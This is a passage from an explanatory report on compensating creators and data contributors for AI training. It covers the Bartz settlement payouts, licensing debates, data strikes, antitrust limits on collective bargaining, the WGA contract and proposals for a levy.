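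The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website scheduled the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, for the week of November 23, 2026. Payment is delayed for books whose claimants disagree about how to split the money. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) puts the first installment at $2,203.56 a book and reports that Anthropic's stock market listing made the rest due within 30 days. Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reports that payments were reaching authors by November 28. Self-published authors keep the whole award, but authors with a traditional publisher get half by default. These figures imply that a traditionally published author would get a little over $1,500 a book in total, less than the $2,500 that a HarperCollins author got for agreeing to a license.

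The settlement compensates authors for how Anthropic obtained their books. The payment does not depend on what a book added to Claude, and it brings no further income from later models, unlike the equity in Anthropic's 2021 memo. The settlement also does not set a price for future training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys a copy of a book can train on it without the author's permission or further payment.

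Other judges may rule more favorably to either side than he did. In a similar case against Meta, a different judge held that training on books from pirate websites was fair use (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, *Market Design for AI*, 2026). But the judge stressed that the case might have gone the other way if the authors who sued had produced better evidence.

### Should artists claim pay as workers or as owners?

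The HarperCollins payments and the *Bartz* settlement were both based on copyright, but Parker and Goldenfein (2025) argue in *Labor not property* that artists are making a mistake by relying on it. They write mainly about music, where three record companies control around 70 percent of the world market, and they never mention Posner or Weyl. Musicians cannot negotiate individually over enormous datasets, so license fees would go to labels and other intermediaries. A label could also refuse to sign anyone who opted out of AI training. If the fees were then divided according to streams, the ten most-streamed artists would get around 36 percent.

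Parker and Goldenfein also object on principle. A music model learns how genres work, and they argue that paying record companies for this would turn harmony, rhythm and style, which generations of musicians created together, into private property. They would prefer a collectively managed wage for artists, funded partly by AI companies, but admit that this "may feel impossible".

They are right about where much of the money goes. Reddit, for example, licensed its users' posts to AI companies without paying the users. But labor law gives musicians no more claim on AI companies than it gives journalists, unless legislators extend it. A property right at least lets its owner sue, which is how the writers who sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic* got money from a company they had never worked for.

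The two approaches worked together at *Le Monde*. The newspaper had content to license, and its journalists' union got them a quarter of the proceeds. Artists might likewise use copyright to make AI companies pay, and organize as workers to get a larger share of that money from their publishers and labels. This would work only if copyright applies to training. Parker and Goldenfein doubt that the labels will win on this point, and if they are right, the case for a wage becomes much stronger.

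### Can licensing supply enough data?

Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that AI developers can license only from large rights holders, which are too few to supply the training data for a leading model. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Sag and his coauthor Peter Yu calculated that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce that much text, which would still lack the variety a general model needs. Sag accepts that the newspaper may be worth paying for, but does not accept that licensing deals could replace free use of the open web.

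Stratton, a former lawyer for the American publishers' association, gives the best reply in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (2025). He sets aside amateur writing and argues that licensing professional work is manageable. One publisher could license more than 100,000 titles, while Books3, a pirated collection that several developers reportedly used, has about 190,000. Licenses with 15 news groups would cover roughly 10 to 13 percent of the web addresses in three versions of a well-known training dataset. The cost does not look prohibitive. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title, 190,000 books would cost $950 million, less than Anthropic agreed to pay in *Bartz*.

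Stratton adds that developers have a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Courts deciding on fair use consider the effect on the market for a work, so a functioning market for licenses weakens the developers' defense. He suspects this is why some of them call their licenses "access agreements". The term seems fair for Reddit, since it could not have sued over the copying anyway, but less convincing for a publisher that owns its articles.

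Sag and Stratton could both be right if developers paid for books and news and relied on fair use for everything else. That would be a reasonable result for professional writers but a poor one for Posner and Weyl's original proposal, because ordinary users would not be paid for their posts.

### Would payment improve what people produce?

Posner and Weyl expected people to supply better data if they were paid. The deals so far are poor evidence on this, because most cover archives, and payment cannot improve work that already exists. Commissioned work would be a better test, but the survey does not compare its quality with that of unpaid data. Two theoretical models from 2026 describe how payment might affect creators in future.

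Luo and colleagues model a platform with two creators, one of whom produces better work than the other. Customers can buy a creator's work or prompt an AI system trained on it. Staying on the platform costs each creator something, and a creator who leaves takes her data with her. If the platform pays nothing for training, the weaker creator stays only if

αDP ≥ c

where D is the demand for her work, P is its price, α is her share of the revenue and c is her cost of staying. The platform wants her data, so it sets a price at which she can still sell enough to stay. If the platform also has to share its AI revenue, R, equally between the two creators, the condition becomes

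α(DP + R/2) ≥ c

Her share of R may now cover her costs even if she sells nothing. The platform can therefore raise the price of creators' work and push customers toward the AI, which is no better or cheaper than before. The weaker creator loses all her sales. Both creators still earn more than they would without the payments, but customers are worse off.

The model fixes the quality of each creator's work, so it cannot show whether payment improves that work. The displacement result also depends on the creators' bargaining power, which they have because there are only two of them and the platform's AI earns nothing without their data. One photographer among millions lacks that power over a real platform, which has little reason to protect her sales even if it pays her nothing. Payment can remove that protection only where it exists, perhaps among creators who could credibly threaten to leave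 together. The result holds under some changes to the assumptions, including moderately difficult prompting, but if prompting takes enough effort, customers go back to buying from creators.

In a model by Dai and colleagues, creators choose how much effort to put in. They find that strong property rights lead to too little effort, partly because a dominant AI company can hold prices down. Creators' works also overlap, so each sale gives the company some of what other creators offer and lowers the price of those creators' work. The shortfall in effort is worse for innovative creators than for those who follow common trends. They call this the "originality penalty", and it arises because the AI company in the model prefers representative data.

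The penalty is measured against what would be best for society, so original creators would not necessarily do better if AI companies could use their work for free. Dai and colleagues reject free use too. Their result is a reason to doubt that a market would reward originality enough, but it does not show that payment makes work worse. Unusual data can also be worth more to AI companies, as with text in a rare language. An experimental novelist is more likely to suffer the penalty, because few people ask a chatbot to imitate her style.

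In a second version of the model, creators use AI in their own work. The better the AI gets, the more they rely on it and the more alike their work becomes, until the training data is so uniform that the AI gets worse. Dai and colleagues suggest an intermediary that would bargain for all creators together and pay more for original work. In their model, this restores the right incentives only if the intermediary has full information, which existing methods of valuing data are far from providing.

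## Bargaining as a group over training data

*Le Monde*'s journalists got a quarter of their newspaper's AI licensing revenue because they bargained together. Posner and Weyl hoped that data unions would do the same for everyone whose data trains AI. Whether they can depends on how much a company loses when many people withdraw their data at once, and on whether the law lets those people coordinate.

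### How large a strike has to be

Suppose that a million people contribute data worth $100 million in total to a company, and that this value grows with the 0.1 power of the number taking part. With n contributors, it is

V(n) = $100 million × (n / 1,000,000)^0.1

| Who withdraws | Company's loss | Loss per striker |
|---|---|---|
| One person | $10 | $10 |
| 30 percent | $3.5 million | $12 |
| 50 percent | $6.7 million | $13 |
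| 90 percent | $20.6 million | $23 |
| 99 percent | $36.9 million | $37 |
| Everyone | $100 million | $100 |

The last column is the most the company would pay each striker to return. If the two sides split the gain equally, each striker would get about $6 in a 30 percent strike.

A person who leaves alone costs the company only a tenth of the average contribution, because those who remain supply nearly the same thing. A strike by 30 percent of contributors costs it only slightly more per striker, and most of the leverage comes when the last few contributors join. When 99 percent are on strike, the 10,000 people still contributing support $63 million of value, or about $6,300 each, so the company could offer them a lot of money to keep contributing.

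The exponent is invented, and a higher one would give everyone more bargaining power. If value grew with the square root of participation, a 30 percent strike would cost the company $54 per striker. But one person leaving alone would cost it $50, so the strike would still add little to the loss each member could threaten alone.

Small groups can bargain more effectively if nobody else can supply their data. If 10,000 speakers of a rare language supply all the text behind a service worth $5 million, they can jointly threaten a loss of $5 million, or $500 per speaker, by withholding it. A data union therefore needs to cover almost everyone or represent people whose data is hard to replace.

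### Data strikes against recommender systems and language models

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites Posner and Weyl's call for data unions and describes the power the public could gain by threatening to withhold data from a company or use data against it. In a data strike, people withdraw their data together to force a company to change its terms. People can also poison a company's data by supplying misleading examples, or give their data to a competitor.

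The computer scientist Nicholas Vincent has simulated data strikes against recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on what users liked before. By concentrating on one genre of film, strikers could make its recommendations worse without affecting other genres. Heavy users also influence these systems disproportionately, so organizers might do better to recruit them than to recruit at random.

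Getting enough people to join would be hard. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents were interested in changing how they use technology to protest against a company, and 30 percent were already doing so. Even if everyone interested joined one strike, each would have only $13 of leverage in the example above. People who quit a service also tend to leave their data behind. Among those who deleted the dating app Grindr, only a minority tried to close their accounts or remove their information.

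Those simulations are now mainly of historical interest. A recommender system needs a steady supply of recent data on its users' behavior, whereas a language model that has trained on a novelist's book needs nothing more from her. Since developers keep copies of their datasets, deleting the original helps only if regulators make companies retrain or discard their models. The US Federal Trade Commission set some precedent in 2021 when it forced a company to delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

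Developers of language models also have more substitutes for withheld text. If one newspaper withholds an article, others may report the same facts, which copyright does not protect. Developers can generate synthetic data with existing models, and some train on the output of a competitor's model, which may have learned from the text the strikers are withholding. A strike can therefore be more effective for new work than for old work. Reporters with exclusive news have some leverage, at least until other outlets report it.

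### The 2025 case for collective bargaining

Vincent returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, written with Matthew Prewitt of RadicalxChange and Hanlin Li. The paper draws on the data-as-labor literature, including the 2018 economics paper. But where Posner and Weyl blamed monopsony, it starts from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero.

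Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting insights from a large body of text have kept the price of information high. AI removes much of that difficulty. Vincent and colleagues expect producers to respond by publishing less, while the gains from public information go to whoever has the capital to exploit it. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", a few actors or even one would control most of the economy's information and money.

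Their remedy is a set of trusted organizations that hold data for large groups of producers and release it to AI companies on negotiated terms. Besides setting pay, those terms could limit what a company does with a model or require it to report how it uses the data. They ask antitrust agencies to declare these organizations legal, and researchers to improve methods of measuring what data contributes. They also want producers to close off ways for AI companies to train on their work without negotiating.

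They argue that one rival approach, direct regulation, would be slow, hard to coordinate between countries and vulnerable to the AI companies' political influence. They argue that another, making models openly available, would not spread power much if the best models stayed closed or if making money from open ones took a lot of capital. The objection about political influence also applies to their own plan, because AI companies could use that influence to block an antitrust exemption.

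This position paper does not estimate how many producers would have to join. The authors want a broad coalition of unions, publishers, academics and online communities. The strike example requires broad coverage, but that also makes agreement harder, since a newspaper and its freelancers may want different things from the same negotiation.

### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law generally forbids competing sellers from agreeing on a price, even if they are small and the buyer is enormous. Unions are exempt when they bargain over employees' wages. Freelance writers and people who own copyrights usually count as independent sellers, so a joint refusal to license their work could look like a cartel's boycott. A data union would therefore face much less antitrust risk if the law treated data as labor and the union's members as workers.

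An antitrust safe harbor is a legal exemption that would let rights holders negotiate jointly without being treated as a cartel. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 gives farmers a similar exemption. It lets them sell their produce together through cooperatives, and it allows the Secretary of Agriculture to intervene if a cooperative uses its power to raise prices unduly. Vincent and colleagues concede in a footnote that organized data producers might themselves become a harmful "labor cartel", and similar oversight could address that risk.

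The comparison with farming is limited, because a dairy has to pay for milk and keeps needing more, while an AI company may already have the text. If training is fair use, the company can ignore a joint refusal to license any text it can lawfully obtain.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress "should consider enabling" systems through which rights holders could bargain jointly with AI providers "without incurring antitrust liability". But it adds that such a law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required", and it states the administration's view that training does not violate copyright. Creators could therefore bargain as a group, but AI companies might not need to negotiate with them. The recommendation covers only rights holders, not other people whose data is used to train AI.

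The closest bill in Congress, Representative Deborah Ross's Protect Working Musicians Act, is narrower still. It would let small music copyright owners bargain jointly with streaming platforms and AI companies, or jointly refuse to license to them. Houghton (2026), in *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers*, describes the bill as a response to the White House framework, though Ross first introduced a version in September 2023.

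Under the U.S. Congress bill *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (2026), an owner qualifies by earning less than $1 million a year in licensing revenue or by being a small business. The bill's findings include the marginal value problem, which is that a platform can usually do without any single artist's work. But the three big record companies would presumably be outside the group. Even if every eligible musician joined, they might be in the same position as the 30 percent strikers, unless they had music an AI company could not replace.

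Read literally, the bill would also take away the exemption as soon as musicians negotiated with most AI companies. One condition of the exemption is that negotiations involve only the music owners and a "Dominant Online Music Distribution Platform", which the bill defines as a listening service with more than $100 million in annual music revenue. Most AI companies are not listening services. Ross surely did not intend this result. The condition might also stop a union or an agent from negotiating for musicians.

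Ross introduced the bill in May and again on June 10. By August, the May version had not moved past the House Judiciary Committee, according to LegiList's *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (2026). None of the bills described in the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), updated on November 17, provides for joint bargaining. Those bills would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted works, or help copyright owners find out whether a developer used their works. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, expects the issue to carry over to the Congress that meets in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce unfinished bills.

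### What the Writers Guild has won

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, needs no new exemption because it bargains with its members' employers. It went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios had wanted to put off discussing AI until 2026. The resulting contract did not stop them from training AI on scripts they owned, but writers kept the right to argue that such training exploited their work, and the two sides agreed to meet at least twice a year.

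The next contract runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030. According to the WGA's summary (2026), a company must notify the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. The summary mentions no ban on training and no guaranteed payment. Because the duty to notify arises when a company licenses work, it may not cover a studio that trains its own system.

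That is a small gain for one of the best-organized groups of writers in the world. The Guild had bargaining power but used most of it on other terms. The same contract will bring a projected $321 million in extra contributions to its health fund, and WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026) explains that negotiators accepted a four-year term to get that money. The Guild has leverage over the studios because they need new scripts, but it doesn't have that leverage over an AI company that needs only old ones.

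### Licenses, levies and compensation for losses

In collective licensing, an organization grants permission on behalf of many owners and divides the fees among them, as performing rights societies do in music. The European Parliament called for voluntary collective licensing in a resolution of March 10, 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026).

The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson doubts that group bargaining would work for AI. In *Generative AI* (2025), her slides for a conference talk, she points out that outside music, the United States lacks collecting societies able to handle the licensing. It is often unclear whether an author or her publisher owns the right to license training, and the judges in the *Bartz* and Meta cases both denied that authors were entitled to control the market for training licenses. Samuelson also expects that transaction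 costs "would likely swamp payouts". Stephens, in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, complains that in a related law review article Samuelson "manages to raise just about every objection conceivable".

Her point about costs depends on the size of the payment. A fund can afford to track down an author who is owed $3,000, as in the *Bartz* settlement, but not a Reddit user who is owed 60 cents. Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) argues that reducing such costs is the main purpose of collective management. The Center sells collective licenses, so it has a financial interest in this view.

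One of Samuelson's own examples gives creators a reason to try bargaining as a group. In a case about photocopying by Texaco's scientists, the court ruled against fair use partly because the Copyright Clearance Center had begun offering licenses. This fits Stratton's point that a market for licenses weakens the fair use defense. But Samuelson warns that the reasoning is circular, and courts have not always accepted it.

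A levy is a compulsory charge on AI companies, with the proceeds distributed to creators. The advocacy group Open Future published a detailed plan for one, *Sharing the Value of AI training*, on November 10, 2026. The plan would require any company that sells access to a model trained on publicly available content to pay a percentage of its EU revenue into a single fund, wherever it had trained the model. In return, owners of that content could no longer opt out of training. Most of the money would go to creators and other rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects.

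This avoids pricing each work before training, but collecting societies would still have to divide the money. The plan leaves the percentage open. Open Future consulted the French developer Mistral, and the plan builds on Mistral's call for a levy. Developers have an obvious interest in a scheme that replaces opt-outs and legal uncertainty with a predictable charge.

In 1992 Congress put a levy on digital audio recorders to compensate music owners for home copying. Samuelson recounts that the computer industry had hard drives excluded, and the technology soon bypassed the law. An AI levy could fail in a similar way if a company stopped selling access to its model and built it into a search engine or a phone instead. Open Future lists the question of how to count such "deemed model access" as unsettled.

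The economist Joshua Gans has proposed letting developers of large models train without permission and then compensating creators who can prove that they lost money. Developers would not have to negotiate with millions of owners in advance, and the payment would reflect the creator's loss instead of her work's tiny effect on the model. Proving the loss would be difficult, as it was for the writers who sued Meta. An artist whose work made no difference to the model could not show that copying it caused her loss.

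| | Who decides the price | Who is paid | Users with no copyright to license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective bargaining | The group and the AI company | Members of the group | Paid if they organize and can withhold data |
| Collective licensing | The licensing body and AI companies, or the government if licenses are compulsory | Copyright owners | Nothing |
| Open Future's levy | EU lawmakers | Creators, other rights holders and public institutions | Nothing directly |
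| Gans's proposal | A court or similar body, case by case | Creators who prove a loss | Probably nothing |

Bargaining is the only approach that offers anything to people who contribute clicks, ratings or searches, the users Posner and Weyl mostly had in mind in 2018. But a strike is also least likely to work for these users.

### Large developers and the open web

Requiring companies to pay for data could protect those that can most easily afford it. Samuelson suspects that established firms would be happy to have "the ladder pulled up behind them", and Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* warns that licensing costs could become another barrier to entry. Samuelson also fears for nonprofit researchers, because none of the companies now in court has any reason to argue that such researchers should be treated separately.

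The danger to newcomers is greatest with fixed prices, because a flat fee per book is the same whether a developer has a billion customers or none. A percentage of revenue costs a newcomer little, and Open Future would exempt research and the release of open-source models. Ross's bill sets a revenue threshold for streaming platforms but not for AI companies, so musicians could jointly refuse to deal with an AI startup too.

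Vincent replies that the present uncertainty will also benefit only a few companies in the long run. The *Bartz* settlement supports this view, since few startups could have survived a $1.5 billion bill. Clear rules with modest charges might be easier for small developers to bear than free data that comes with the risk of a ruinous lawsuit.

The threat to the open web is harder to answer. Vincent and colleagues want producers to publish in ways that stop AI companies from training without permission, but such barriers can also keep out archives, researchers and ordinary readers. To avoid this, they suggest licenses that leave material free to everyone except the market leaders. These would help only if the leaders obeyed them or a court enforced them, and neither is likely if training is fair use.

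Letting AI companies train for free does not keep the web open either. Fagan (2026) observes that AI summaries have sharply reduced visits to the sites they draw on, and that publishers have responded with paywalls and other restrictions. Open Future's plan would give publishers a reason to stay open, because its fund would pay for publicly available work, while publishers would have to seek their own license fees for anything behind a paywall. A newspaper that can sell its archive for millions may still earn more by keeping the paywall.
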